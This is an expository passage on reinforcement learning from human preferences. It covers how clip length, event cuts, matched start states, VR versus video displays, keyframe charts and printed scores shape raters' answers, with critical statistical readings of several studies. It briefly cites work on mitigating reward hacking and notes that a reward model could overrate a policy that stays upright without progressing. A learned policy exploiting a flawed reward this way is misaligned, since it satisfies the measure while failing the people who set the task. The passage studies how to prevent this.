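The regret figures in the table are calculated for a rater who knows where the goal is and expects perfect driving after the clip ends. Real raters may know less or expect something else. If the goal is off screen and nobody has mentioned it, a rater can only count moves and coins, so A looks better by 1. To a rater who knows about the goal and expects the vehicle in A to turn round at once, A looks worse by 5. To one who expects it to carry on in the wrong direction for three more moves first, A looks worse by 11. At β = 0.2, these three raters would pick A 55%, 27% and 10% of the time, although they all want the same thing from the vehicle.

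When the interface leads all raters to imagine the missing part of a trajectory in the same way, it biases their answers, and collecting more answers won't remove the bias. If raters imagine that part differently, the differences in their answers look like disagreement about driving.

Knox and colleagues give an example with a car moving fast near a brick wall. One clip ends just before the car crashes into the wall. In the other, the car starts out heading for a crash but escapes with a scrape. Only the scrape is penalized within the clips, so the first clip has the higher partial return. Most people would presumably infer the crash and prefer the second clip. They can infer it because the outcome is obvious, but the outcome is often unclear in an ordinary overtaking clip that ends with the car still in the oncoming lane.

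### Which reading fits people's choices

Knox and colleagues compared how well partial return and regret explain people's actual answers. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and taught them a game in which a delivery van moves around a 10-by-10 grid. The instructions gave the gains and losses in dollars: reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, with small amounts for coins and roadblocks. Participants drove the van themselves before judging anyone else's driving.

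Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments and could also answer "same" or "can't tell". The researchers removed the data of people who did badly on comprehension questions or who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. This left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

Regret predicted people's answers better than partial return did. On answers held out from fitting, regret had a cross-entropy of 0.57 and partial return 0.62, where lower is better and pure guessing gives 0.69. This means regret gave a typical answer a probability of about 57%, and partial return gave it about 54%. Neither describes people's choices very well, though the two options in some pairs may have been close.

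There is also more direct evidence that people consider more than the rewards inside the clip. Knox and colleagues found that, among pairs with the same difference in partial return, the change in state value still predicted people's answers, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. Because the game was deterministic, these results can't distinguish regret from change in expected return.

Assuming regret helped learning most when there were few answers. With training sets of roughly 18 to 90 answers, programs that assumed regret found near-optimal driving more often than programs that assumed partial return. With about 180 answers or more, both always found it. If anything, the comparison favored partial return, because the researchers had collected a second batch of pairs solely to help it. Without that batch, the programs that assumed partial return produced policies that did worse than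 random driving.

These raters had learned the rewards and the map, so they knew what lay beyond each cut. Someone judging an unfamiliar car on an unfamiliar road has to guess what comes next. The regret model also assumes that raters can recognise good decisions. Knox and colleagues deliberately designed their task so that bad moves were easy to spot but the best move was often hard to find. They suspect that people can judge by either decisions or outcomes, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have since shown that training can move raters towards either partial return or regret.

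People who judged perfectly by regret would convey more than people who judged perfectly by partial return. Suppose a safe action yields 0, and a risky one has a 50% chance of winning some amount and a 50% chance of losing 10. Taking the risk is right if the prize is 11 and wrong if it is 9. A rater who always picks the clip with the higher partial return ranks the win above the safe option and the safe option above the loss, whatever the prize. A program can't learn from these rankings whether to gamble, no matter how many it receives. A rater who judges by regret ranks both the win and the loss above the safe option when the prize is 11, and below it when the prize is 9. Knox and colleagues prove more generally that a program with unlimited answers based on regret can identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one.

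### Short clips and long clips

If raters can't see the consequences of an action because the clip ends too soon, a longer clip can help, but it takes more of their time and makes their answers less precise.

Christiano and colleagues reported in 2017 that raters needed a while to understand the situation in very short clips, while for longer clips the time per answer grew roughly linearly with clip length. They tried to pick the shortest length at which this linear growth had set in, so that raters didn't spend most of their time getting their bearings. Longer clips gave the program significantly more information per clip but significantly less per frame. In the video games, longer clips were also often easier to compare than single frames because they gave more context. The program never learned to beat the first level of Qbert from human answers, and the researchers suggested that short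 clips of the game may have been confusing.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows why the best clip length may lie somewhere in the middle. Suppose each query takes 2 seconds of orientation plus the time to watch both clips once. Queries with one-second clips then take 4 seconds, those with five-second clips take 12, and those with ten-second clips take 22. If raters answer 65%, 85% and 90% of these queries correctly, they supply about 1.0, 2.0 and 1.4 bits per minute. Five-second clips yield the most information per minute because the extra context improves accuracy enough to justify the added time, while going on to ten seconds improves it only a little more. The calculation treats all errors as random, so it overstates the value of short clips if they consistently hide the oncoming car.

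In the more recent *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026), eight people graded clips of simulated robots. One of the robots, Hopper, has a single leg and is supposed to move forward by hopping. Its episodes can last 1,000 steps. The researchers judged 50-step clips too short to assess its behaviour and set the limit at 200, because much longer clips tend to be harder for reward learning methods. Length mattered partly because the grading guidance placed several hops in a row above a single hop, and a rater can't recognise a series of hops in a clip that ends after the first.

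When Hopper fell over before the 200-step limit, the episode and the clip both ended, so short clips mostly showed failures. Raters may have learned to grade partly by length. This does little harm while longer clips do show better performance, but a reward model trained on these ratings could overrate a later policy that stays upright without moving forward.

Both teams chose a clip length by judgement, and neither reported a controlled trial in which people saw the same behaviour cut at different points. They worked with simulated robots and video games, so their experience gives little idea of how many answers about a real car would change if the clip ran two seconds longer.

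### One answer for many moments

Precision is lost when a single answer covers a long stretch of behaviour. Suppose a 20-second clip contains a jerky start, a smooth pass and a close cut-in, and the rater prefers the other clip. Her answer doesn't show what she disliked, and working that out is called the credit assignment problem. A program can use other comparisons to tell whether it was the jerky start or the close cut-in, but only if the two don't always occur together.

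*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) measured how much performance drops when policies are trained on single-step scores inferred from preferences between whole segments. The researchers trained a model to score each step of a segment so that the totals matched the preferences. Many different sets of step scores give the same total, so the scores for single steps are unreliable even when the totals are right. The researchers then trained policies for ten simulated robot-arm tasks, using either the single-step scores or the segment totals. With 500 preferences, the policies trained on totals succeeded 78% of the time, while those trained on single steps succeeded 67% or 63% of the time, depending on the type of network.

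Taranovic and colleagues also varied the segment length while keeping the amount of training data roughly constant. Training on single steps got sharply worse as segments grew from one step to about 16 and stayed poor after that. Training on totals was much more stable. The preferences came from a trained policy standing in for an expert, which doesn't get tired or lose track and needs no context to judge a single step. The experiment therefore tests only how segment length affects the learning algorithm. Taranovic and colleagues say that one-step segments would give a person too little context for a reliable judgment.

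This result suggests that long clips do worse partly because of how the program uses the answers. However, giving every step in a segment the same weight works best when good and bad actions come in long runs. In the 20-second clip above, this method would mark down the smooth pass as much as the cut-in.

Designers can also have raters watch a whole trajectory but judge it in short segments, so that they have the full context for every label. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) describes such a scheme for learning what counts as unsafe. After the rater has seen the trajectory, a program divides it into consecutive segments, and the rater marks each one as safe or unsafe. A segment is unsafe if it contains even one unsafe state. This method requires more labels as the segments get shorter. A one-minute drive needs 6 labels with ten-second segments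 and 30 with two-second segments.

Longer segments take less effort to label, but an unsafe label also counts against any safe states in the segment. Suppose that approaching a pedestrian crossing is safe, but 60 of the 100 segments showing an approach also contain a near miss. The method learns from how often a state appears in safe and unsafe segments, so it will classify the approach as unsafe. Shorter segments separate more of the approaches from the near misses. Chirra and colleagues prove that this error makes the learned rule too cautious, never too lax, provided that the feedback is accurate and covers every state. Their guarantee that the error disappears holds only when each segment is a single step.

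Seeing the whole trajectory first may create a different problem. A rater who knows that the overtaking ended in a crash may judge the decision to pull out more harshly than she would have before seeing the crash, which is fair if the crash was predictable but not if it was bad luck. Chirra and colleagues' rule limits this effect by having raters judge whether an unsafe state occurred within the segment. An open question such as "Which part was better?" would not limit it.

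The simplest way to avoid hidden consequences is to leave the trajectory whole. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses preferences over whole trajectories to reduce the problems caused by assuming the wrong reading of those preferences. Its experiments used simulated preferences, so they don't show whether people can reliably compare two long recordings. Christiano and colleagues instead had people compare short segments. They gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier researchers who had used whole trajectories, in less than ten times as much human time.

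### Cutting at events

Fixed-length clips often cut off part of a maneuver because they are timed without regard to what the car is doing. Suppose a merge takes 8 seconds, from the first sideways movement until the car has settled in its new lane, and a program takes 10-second clips at random times. Of the clips that show any part of the merge, only 11% show all of it. Doubling the clip length to 20 seconds raises this to 43%. For a robot arm's 3-second grasp, the figure for 10-second clips is 54%, so nearly half still leave out the beginning or the end.

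A program can instead start the clip when the car begins to change lanes and stop it when the car has settled in the new lane. The rater then sees one complete decision and its immediate result, and her answer covers little else. A good event cut ends in a state whose value is easy to judge. The rater has to guess less about what happens next when the car is settled in its lane, with clear gaps in front and behind, than when it is straddling the line.

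Cutting a trajectory around events requires a definition of the event, which can bias the selection of clips. Software that detects only completed merges will miss those the car abandoned halfway, which may be the very examples needed to train a reward model. The selection of keyframes in driving datasets raises a similar concern. An event can also have consequences after it ends, such as the car behind having to brake two seconds later. Including a few seconds before and after the event would show such consequences while adding little viewing time.

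Kharyal and colleagues used another rule in their experiments with simulated feedback. Half the time their program chose a random segment of a trajectory, and half the time it chose the segment with the highest predicted return. Choosing by predicted return draws attention to promising behaviour but can hide failures. If the reward model already penalises crashes, the highest-scoring segment of a drive that ends in a crash will usually stop before the impact, and a rater who sees only that segment may rate the driving as good.

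### Matching start states and durations

Two clips are easiest to compare when they begin in the same situation. Suppose one vehicle starts 5 moves from the goal and moves two further away, while another starts 20 moves from the goal and moves two closer. Both have a partial return of −2. The first has a regret of 4 and the second a regret of 0, but the first ends much closer to the goal. A rater who judges by final position will therefore pick the first vehicle, even though it drove worse.

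Starting both vehicles in the same state removes this advantage from the comparison. A simulator that can restore a saved state can easily restart the same encounter with the van, letting the car wait in one version and overtake in the other. Christiano and colleagues did not assume that they could reset their systems this way, so their segments generally began in different states. They acknowledged that this makes the answers harder to interpret, although their method still worked. Recordings from real roads rarely contain the same situation twice. The closest substitute is to match recorded situations on speed, distance and traffic, which leaves some differences uncontrolled.

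Equal durations also give both clips the same time to collect rewards or penalties, but under partial return they remove some information. If both clips last ten seconds, adding the same amount to the reward for every second raises both totals equally and changes no answer. The program therefore can't determine from the answers whether each second on the road brings a penalty or a reward. Knox and colleagues show how serious this can be in tasks that end when the vehicle reaches its goal. If the reward for each move is −1, the best policy is to hurry to the goal, but if it is +1, the best policy may be never to arrive. Both rewards predict the same answers about equal-length clips that stop before the goal.

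In the researchers' own grid tasks, programs that assumed partial return failed catastrophically until a workaround was added. One way to restore the missing information is to let some clips run past the end of the task, as B's clip does in the last row of the table. The clips still have the same length, but the vehicle that arrives early stops receiving a penalty for each move, so the answers can show that time matters. For the car behind the delivery van, both clips could start from the same moment and run until the slower version has also passed the van or reached the next junction.

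## Experiments that changed the display

Two interfaces can show the same clip very differently. One rater may see the scene from above, like a map, while another sees it through a headset from near the robot's path. An interface can also jump to a collision, draw a chart beside the clip or print a score above it. Researchers have tried all of these with people judging recorded robots, but it has been hard to tell whether a new display made the raters more reliable or changed what they preferred.

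### One robot, three views

In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues asked 31 people how a small simulated robot on wheels should drive past a person standing among boxes. Participants saw the robot in three displays. In virtual reality (VR), they wore a headset and stood where the simulated person stood. First-person video showed the view from the same spot, but on an ordinary monitor and with the camera following the robot. Top-down video showed the whole route from above, with a wooden mannequin in the person's place.

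The pairs came from a method that de Heuvel, Seiler and Bennewitz had described in *EnQuery* (2024). The method trains several policies to behave differently, then has two of them drive from the same start to the same goal. *EnQuery* argues that people answer more reliably when only the behaviour differs. The researchers removed paths with collisions or loops, built a pool of 500 pairs, and drew 25 for each participant.

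Each participant judged their own set of 25 pairs in all three displays, which gave 2,325 answers. The order of the displays was random, as was the order of the pairs within each display. The two paths in a pair played one after the other, each preceded by a two-second label, A or B. Participants could choose only after both paths had finished, and they couldn't replay either path or call a tie. Nothing on the screen marked the start or the goal.

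Participants felt more confident in their judgments and had more fun with the VR headset than with either video. They also found it easier to express a preference and understand the space in VR than with first-person video. When they ranked the displays at the end, 81.2% put VR first for usefulness. For intention to use, 90.6% put VR first and nobody put first-person video first. Rankings for ease of use did not differ significantly.

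None of this measures whether their answers were better. De Heuvel and colleagues cite an experiment by LeMasurier and colleagues on planning a robot's work, in which mouse and keyboard led to higher task performance but VR led to fewer collisions, so which interface was better depended on the measure.

### What 69% agreement can mean

De Heuvel and colleagues found that participants gave the same answer in VR and top-down video for 69.2% of pairs, in VR and first-person video for 68.6%, and in the two types of video for 67.0%. They conclude that preferences change with the interface and advise against switching interfaces during data collection.

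The conclusion doesn't follow from these figures alone. Each participant saw each pair only once per display, so the data don't show how often they would have contradicted themselves within one display. By the formula for retest consistency, a rater who slips on 19% of her answers agrees with herself 69% of the time, so slips at that rate would produce the observed agreement even if no one's preferences had shifted. The table lists other possibilities consistent with 69% agreement, assuming slips are independent and equally common in both displays.

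| Slips in each display | Agreement on repeats within one display | Pairs on which the usual answer must reverse between displays |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 31% |
| 5% | 91% | 27% |
| 10% | 82% | 20% |
| 15% | 75% | 11% |
| 19% | 69% | 0% |

The display may therefore have reversed nearly a third of the preferences or none of them. Slip rates of about 18% in VR, 20% in top-down video and 21% in first-person video would reproduce all three agreement figures to within half a point, again without any shift in preferences. VR is not necessarily the most reliable display, because the standard errors of the three averages are roughly 2 points, about as large as the differences between them.

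A slip rate near 20% is quite possible here. In each comparison, participants saw each path only once, had to remember the first while watching the second, and had to pick a winner even when they saw no difference. But they judged every pair three times within about an hour, and anyone who remembered an earlier choice and repeated it would have raised the agreement.

Repeating ten pairs in each display would have added 30 queries to the 75 that each person answered. With 31 people, that would have given 310 repeats per display and a standard error of about 3 points, which is small enough to distinguish a consistency of 82% from one of 69%.

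### Which way the answers moved

The researchers also compared the two paths a participant chose when their choice on a pair changed between displays. On a monitor, people tended to choose the shorter, straighter path, which sometimes brought the robot closer to the person, while in VR they tended to choose the wider curve. They also tended to choose straighter paths in the top-down video than in the other video.

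One possible reason for this is that a robot passing close by may feel more threatening when it seems to be in the room. Another is that a view from above makes it obvious that the robot is taking a detour, and that the detour benefits a mannequin rather than a person.

The direction in which choices change between displays is better evidence of a shift in preference than the agreement figures are, because equally frequent mistakes in both displays would cancel out. However, mistakes that are more frequent in one display can also produce a consistent direction. For example, everyone might prefer the wide path but pick it 90% of the time in VR and only 75% of the time on a monitor, where distances are harder to judge. They would then pick the wide path in VR and the direct one on the monitor for 0.9 × 0.25 = 22.5% of pairs, and do the opposite for 0.1 × 0.75 = 7.5%. Three out of four disagreements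 would favour the direct path on the monitor, even though nobody's preference had changed. A display that is harder to read will therefore seem to shift people towards the option they like less.

De Heuvel and colleagues sensibly ran no significance tests on these differences, since they hadn't controlled how the two paths in each pair differed. The direction of the shift is therefore still a hypothesis.

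Even if a shift in preferences were proven, it would be hard to attribute to immersion. Compared with first-person video, the headset adds depth, lets people look around freely, and replaces mouse clicks with pointing at a floating menu. Top-down video differs from VR in who is at risk as well as in viewpoint. In VR, participants judged a robot that drove past them, which comes close to being a different question. The comparison between the two videos has fewer confounds, because people watched both on the same monitor and answered with the same buttons. Agreement between the videos was, if anything, the lowest of the three pairings, so there is no sign here that a headset matters more than camera position.

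For driving, the choice of camera would involve a similar trade-off. A view from above shows whether the oncoming lane was clear when the car pulled out to pass the van, but it gives little sense of how sharply the car swerved. The passenger's view gives a better sense of the swerve but makes it harder to tell whether the lane was clear.

### Three sets of answers, three robots

The researchers then fitted a separate reward model to the answers from each display and trained a policy with it. The learned reward had a weight of 20%, and the robot's original task reward, which covers reaching the goal, saving time, and avoiding collisions and jerky motion, had 80%. A fourth policy used only the task reward. The results are averages over 1,000 random scenes. The "area under the path" measures how far a route bows away from a straight line.

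| Policy trained with | Path length | Area under the path | Closest distance to the person | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VR answers | 4.9 m | 2.2 m² | 1.33 m | 5.8% |
| Top-down answers | 4.9 m | 1.8 m² | 1.20 m | 5.8% |
| First-person answers | 5.4 m | 3.4 m² | 1.28 m | 4.9% |
| Task reward only | 4.9 m | 2.1 m² | 1.25 m | 5.2% |

The VR and top-down policies fit the pattern in the raters' choices. The VR policy kept the greatest distance from the person, while the top-down policy drove straightest and came closest. The first-person policy took the longest and most curved routes of all, which doesn't fit the pattern. When raters' choices differed between VR and first-person video, they had tended to choose the shorter, straighter path in the video.

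Chance in training might explain this. De Heuvel and colleagues do not say how many times they trained each policy. Testing in 1,000 scenes measures the finished policy precisely, but it doesn't show how a second training run would have turned out. If each row of the table comes from a single run, the gap between 1.20 and 1.33 metres could be due to different random seeds. Retraining each policy several times on the same answers would show how large such differences are.

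In any case, the collision rates are too close to show which policy is safer. At a rate of about 5% over 1,000 scenes, the difference between two policies has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, so policies with rates of 4.9% and 5.8% could be equally safe. The policy trained without human answers turned the least over all 1,000 scenes, at 2.8 radians per trip compared with 3.1 to 4.1 for the others. The researchers nevertheless describe the policies trained on human answers as smoother, and illustrate this with four scenes.

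The case for VR therefore depends mainly on participants' own ratings. The advice to stick with one interface is an easy precaution to follow, but the study doesn't establish how much mixing interfaces would harm the data. If the disagreements were only slips, pooling the answers would add no noise beyond what they already contain.

### Pointing out what raters miss

With all three displays, raters had to notice what mattered on their own. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) built an interface that points it out. Before designing anything, they ran a formative study, a small round of observation and interviews. Twelve people used a plain interface, based on the one Christiano and colleagues had used, to compare 36 pairs of clips in which a simulated robot arm picks one of six cans off a table and places it in a bin. Afterwards, the participants watched recordings of their sessions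 and explained what they had been thinking.

Many participants didn't know at first what to judge by. One thought it essential that the robot not knock over a can, but he gave collisions a lower priority after seeing the robot pick up a fallen can without trouble. Others couldn't decide how much a long path should count because they didn't know what length was normal. When raters change their standards partway through, no single reward function fits both their early and late answers.

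Participants also missed details, and one overlooked a can bumping the table. Contact force and power use can't be seen on video, although participants said they would consider them if told about them. Boredom was the third problem, and one participant called the work "incredibly tedious".

To address these problems, FARPLS adds several features to a pair of side-by-side videos. Buttons jump to keyframes (moments such as a collision, the pick-up, the release or the can's highest point) and play them in a loop. If an event occurs in both clips, the two loops play side by side. Small charts show how unusual a clip is. For each clip, software computes eleven features, including speed, path length and contact force. It then selects the feature on which the clip is the most standard deviations from the average, and plots both clips against the whole collection.

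The system also controls the order of the pairs. Raters begin with clips that differ widely, so that they see the range of behaviour early, and get to closer comparisons later. At regular intervals, the program repeats a pair the rater has already judged. If she gives the same answer, the program shows a message praising her for being careful. Otherwise, it shows one suggesting that she take a break.

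### Fewer slips and more minutes

Lyu and colleagues tested the system on 42 new people, split at random into two groups of 21. One group used FARPLS, while the other had the two videos and a progress bar. Everyone judged 105 different pairs drawn from the same 30 clips, plus 10 repeats.

Average retest consistency was 0.79 with the plain videos and 0.89 with FARPLS. Under the consistency formula, this corresponds to a fall in the share of slips from about 12% to about 6%. The conversion is rough because the system's scoring also has a value for ties and some pairs were certainly harder than others.

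The size of the improvement is uncertain too. With only ten repeats, someone whose true consistency is 79% will often score 70% or 90% by chance. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from almost nothing to 20 points. The reported p-value of 0.0046 comes from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. A two-sided test would roughly double it, and the result would still be significant. The FARPLS group also reported less boredom and more encouragement, both at p = 0.042, but a two-sided test would raise those p-values to about 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

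The FARPLS group's more reliable answers took longer to collect, averaging 1,877 seconds per person, 39% more than the plain group's 1,350. Counting the repeats, that is about 16 seconds per query compared with 12. An answer supplies 0.47 bits at the plain display's 12% slip rate and 0.68 bits at FARPLS's 6%. If slips are the only difference, the two displays yield information at about the same rate, with 2.4 bits per minute for the plain display and 2.5 for FARPLS.

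The slower display is most useful to a company with a limited number of recorded near misses, because it gets 44% more information from each answer. A company that pays raters by the hour and can simulate as many clips as it likes gains practically nothing from it. The slower display might compare better in longer sessions, since the FARPLS group sped up more as it worked.

Neither workload nor confidence differed significantly between the groups. On seven-point scales, average workload was 3.28 with the plain videos and 3.00 with FARPLS, and average confidence was 4.81 and 5.29, respectively. Lyu and colleagues interpret this as a sign of overconfidence in the plain-video group, which was less consistent but about as confident. With 21 people per group, though, the data don't show that confidence was equal, because they are also compatible with a gap of more than a full point in favour of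 FARPLS.

The plain group's 79% also helps interpret the VR study. If people judging robot paths were equally consistent within a display, 69% agreement between displays would mean that changing the display reversed their usual answer on about 17% of pairs. But the tasks differ a lot. Lyu's participants could replay the clips and saw them side by side, which probably made their answers more repeatable.

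### Four changes at once

The experiment can't show which part of FARPLS made people more consistent, because keyframes, charts, pair order and messages all changed together. Lyu and colleagues call for studies that test the components separately.

Pair order alone could explain a good part of the gain. The program picked each repeat at random from all the pairs judged so far, so early pairs had more chances of being repeated. On average, about 3.5 of the 10 repeats would come from the first 15 pairs, which make up only 14% of the total. These pairs were selected at random in the plain group but chosen to differ widely in the FARPLS group, which should make them easier to judge, and therefore to judge the same way twice. If people repeated their answers on 97% of these easier pairs and 79% of the rest, overall consistency would be 85%. That would account for more than half of the observed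 improvement, even if the keyframes and charts had no effect.

The messages raise a different problem, because they depended on the same answers that the researchers used to measure consistency. Only the FARPLS group received praise for repeating its judgments. The praise may have made people more attentive, as the designers wanted, but it may also have led some to notice that old pairs kept returning and to try to remember their earlier answers.

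The charts could also raise consistency without improving anyone's judgment, like the printed comfort score in the earlier example, because each repeated pair comes with the same chart. The software selects features to chart by how statistically unusual they are, regardless of their importance. For example, if a clip has an ordinary number of collisions but a slightly odd grip on the can, the chart shows the grip.

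FARPLS seems to have changed what people considered. In interviews, 18 of the 21 people in the plain group said they had neglected power use, 14 contact force and 8 the orientation of the can. The FARPLS group reported noticing all eleven features. One participant said he used minor features such as power use when his main criteria couldn't separate two clips.

Whether that is an improvement depends on the reference judgment. For a warehouse that pays for electricity and needs its cans undented, a rater who knows about power and contact force is better informed. But if people count power use only because a chart draws attention to it, the display has added a preference that they wouldn't otherwise have acted on. Consistency is the same in both cases, so comparing the groups' choices would be more informative. The 30 clips form 435 pairs, and each pair received about five answers per group,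 so researchers could check whether the majority tends to favour different clips with the charts than without them.

Lyu and colleagues did not train a reward model on either set of answers because they thought they had too little data. It is not yet known whether a robot would behave better if it learned from preferences collected with FARPLS.

### A score above each clip

A designer can go further than charting a fact about a clip and show the rater an overall verdict on it. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) tested a learning method that starts from a rough hand-written reward and uses people's preferences to correct it. In one experiment, five volunteers watched pairs of side-by-side animations of a simulated arm opening a window and pressed an arrow key to choose the better one. The interface displayed each segment's partial return, as calculated by the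 simulator, above its animation.

The researchers asked volunteers to avoid ties and showed them each segment's return to help when they couldn't decide. To show that people weren't just choosing the larger number, they present a pair in which the segment with the higher return looks clumsy or indirect. They write that most labellers preferred the segment with the lower return in comparisons of this kind.

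The displayed return didn't determine every answer, but it may still have influenced many of them. If 80% of people would pick the clip with the lower return when no numbers are shown, and 60% pick it when they are, the display has changed one answer in five even though most people still choose the lower return. Cao and colleagues had no group that judged the clips without numbers, and they don't report how often people chose the lower return, so their observation about some memorable cases doesn't test the display's effect.

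The printed return is most likely to matter when people have no firm preference. If an undecided volunteer follows it as intended, her answer reflects the simulator's reward rather than her own judgment. The experiment was meant to test how well the method learns from a few hundred human answers, but some of those answers may have given the program information about the true reward it was supposed to learn. This wouldn't necessarily have favoured one learning method over another, but it could have made learning from people look easier than it is, because there is no true return to print outside a simulator.

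Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have displayed quantities such as return in studies where the reward function was known. A fair test would show the same pairs with the correct return, with a deliberately wrong one, and with no number. If people follow the wrong number as often as the correct one, they aren't using the number to check what they see.

### Playback, side-by-side viewing and live robots

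De Heuvel and colleagues played the two paths one after the other, while Lyu and colleagues and Cao and colleagues showed the clips side by side. None of them varied the arrangement, and comparing their results would not isolate its effect because the robots, tasks and raters also differed.

Playing two clips together could make ratings better or worse than playing them in sequence. A rater who watches clips in sequence has to compare the second with a memory of the first. If both play together, she may be looking at one when something brief happens in the other, such as a bump that lasts a quarter of a second, and without a replay button she won't know she missed it. FARPLS lets raters play the clips together or separately and loop the important moments, which avoids both problems but takes time. In VR, the rater stands at one spot in one scene, so showing two robots at once would change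 the scene. A study that compares a headset with side-by-side video therefore changes whether the clips play together or in sequence, as well as the type of display.

Faster playback would save some of that time. With ten-second paths and two-second labels, one query in the VR study's format takes 24 seconds to watch, and doubling the speed of the paths cuts this to 14. A longer detour still looks longer at double speed, so answers about efficiency should change little. Answers about comfort are more likely to change, because a robot moving at half a metre per second looks twice as fast, and a pass that felt relaxed may look reckless. Slow motion helps raters see exactly when hard braking began, but it could also make the braking look gentle.

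A live robot adds its weight, the sound of its motors and the real possibility of being hit, which no recording has. The headset comes closer to this than a monitor does, but participants still know that nothing can touch them. Live comparisons are harder to control. Somebody has to put the boxes back, the second run never starts from exactly the same position, and the two runs can't take place in the same room at once. Cao and colleagues tested trained policies on a physical arm, but the preferences behind those policies came from a formula applied in simulation. The arm's success is evidence about their learning method but doesn't show how people judge a robot standing in front of them.

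### The same people or separate groups

De Heuvel and colleagues had every participant use every display, while Lyu and colleagues gave each display to a separate group. Only the within-person design can count how many people change their choice when the display changes. Suppose a fifth of people switch from the wide path to the direct one when they take off the headset, and another fifth switch the other way. The share choosing each path stays the same, so a comparison between groups would show no difference. A reward model fitted to everyone's pooled answers would hardly change either. But the display would matter a great deal for a household robot that learns from one owner, because that owner's choice might depend on it.

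Comparing separate groups also requires more participants, because random differences between the groups add to the uncertainty. The FARPLS experiment had 42 participants, and the standard error of the difference was about 5 percentage points. Halving that error would require about 170 participants.

But the within-person design would not have worked for FARPLS, because someone who has learned from the charts to think about contact force will go on thinking about it when the charts disappear. Randomising the order doesn't solve this, because seeing the plain videos first has no comparable effect on how people later judge with the charts. The average difference between the displays would therefore come out too small.

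The same thing could have happened to some degree in the VR study. A participant who flinched as the robot brushed past her in the headset may have remembered it when she saw the same path from above. If so, the displays would have agreed even less if each person had used only one. Researchers could check this using only the first block of each session, before anyone had seen another display, but that leaves only about ten people per display, each with a different set of pairs.

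When separate groups test different interfaces, they need to judge matching pairs, which the FARPLS experiment did not ensure. If both groups had seen the same 105 pairs in the same order, with the same repeats and messages, only the keyframes and charts would have been left to explain a difference. A third group with keyframes but no charts would have separated the effects of keyframes and charts.

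## Changing the question, the training and what raters believe

Two raters can watch the same clips in the same display and judge different things. One may judge what happened in the clip (partial return) and the other how good the decisions were (regret). Knox and colleagues looked for the formula that best describes how people choose, while Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed the interface so that people would follow a given formula. The January 2025 version of their paper described three human studies, and the 2026 revision reports five experiments.

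### A game with a known reward

Most of the experiments used the delivery game in which Knox and colleagues had compared partial return with regret. As before, people learned the rewards and drove the van, then judged pairs of paths, mostly three moves long. In the baseline interface, they answered the question "Which path do you prefer?"

Teaching everyone the same reward separates reasons for a choice that ordinary preference data mix up. A rater who picks the overtaking clip on a real road may have slipped, may be judging only what the clip shows, or may care more about time than the next rater does. The game largely removes differences in taste. If partial return and regret both favour path A and she picks B, she has probably made a mistake. If partial return favours A and regret favours B, as with the coin and the goal, her choice suggests which one she used. Slips could explain a single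 choice like this but not a consistent tilt over hundreds of pairs. Raters may still bring their own tastes to the game, so the researchers removed anyone who ever preferred a path that ended at a sheep to one that didn't.

They measured conformity as the share of answers that matched the target reading, calculated from the taught reward. They also fitted reward functions to the answers and counted how often these led to near-optimal driving, defined as closing more than 90% of the performance gap between random and perfect driving.

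The three interventions were showing raters each path's partial return or regret, training them to use one of these, and rewording the question. One follow-up tested training in a second game, and another tested rewording in a game with chance. In the table, the arrow runs from the control group's conformity to the intervention group's. The last column compares the driving a program learned from each group's answers when those answers were interpreted using the target reading.

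| Intervention | Target reading | Raters (intervention + control) | Answers matching the target | Significant | Learned driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers shown | Partial return | 39 + 42 | 48.6% → 75.3% | Yes | Better |
| Numbers shown | Regret | 43 + 42 | 55.9% → 75.8% | Yes | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10 + 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | Yes | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 + 10 | 68.8% → 75.4% | Yes | Better |
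| Training, new game | Partial return | 10 + 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | Yes | Better |
| Training, new game | Regret | 10 + 10 | 72.9% → 72.6% | No | Better |
| New question | Partial return | 9 + 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | Yes | Better |
| New question | Regret | 9 + 9 | 69.9% → 68.7% | No | Better |
| New question, game with chance | Change in expected return | 10 + 10 | 67.8% → 69.4% | No | Better |
| New question, game with chance | Regret | 10 + 10 | 65.9% → 61.2% | No | Mixed |

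### Numbers beside the path

In the first experiment, one group saw each path's partial return, labelled "score". Another saw each path's regret, labelled "opportunity cost", and the two totals used to calculate it. The control group saw only the paths. All three groups answered "Which shows better behavior?", and nobody told them to use the numbers. They had all seen these quantities while learning to drive, so the groups differed only in what the screen showed while they judged.

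People followed the numbers on about three quarters of the pairs. An unexplained number can evidently sway many answers, so the returns printed above the clips in Cao and colleagues' window-opening experiment now seem more likely to have biased the answers there.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the groups judged different pairs. In some pairs one van finished its trip and the other didn't, and these are probably easy to judge, since finishing is worth plus or minus 50. Such pairs made up 46% of the answers in the partial-return group and 41% in the regret group, but only 21% in the control group. If everyone matched the target on 90% of these easy pairs, with or without numbers, the different mix alone would raise conformity from 49% to about 62% for partial return and from 56% to about 64% for regret. That is a little under half of the gain for partial return and half for regret.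 The researchers also lost the data they had filtered out, so nobody knows how many people failed the comprehension test in each group.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present this experiment only as a proof of concept. To print a path's return, the interface needs the reward function, which the program is supposed to learn from the raters' answers. Printing regret also requires knowing the best possible driving from every position. A designer could instead print the estimate of a half-trained reward model, but raters who followed it would confirm its mistakes.

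### Training raters to use one reading

Raters can be trained without a reward function for the clips they eventually judge. In the second experiment, raters in the partial-return group learned to work out the "score so far" and practised on three paths with feedback. They then judged six pairs without guidance, studied a worked example, and judged six more pairs with feedback on each answer. Finally, they received a warning not to choose a van just because it looked likely to do well later, and judged another six pairs.

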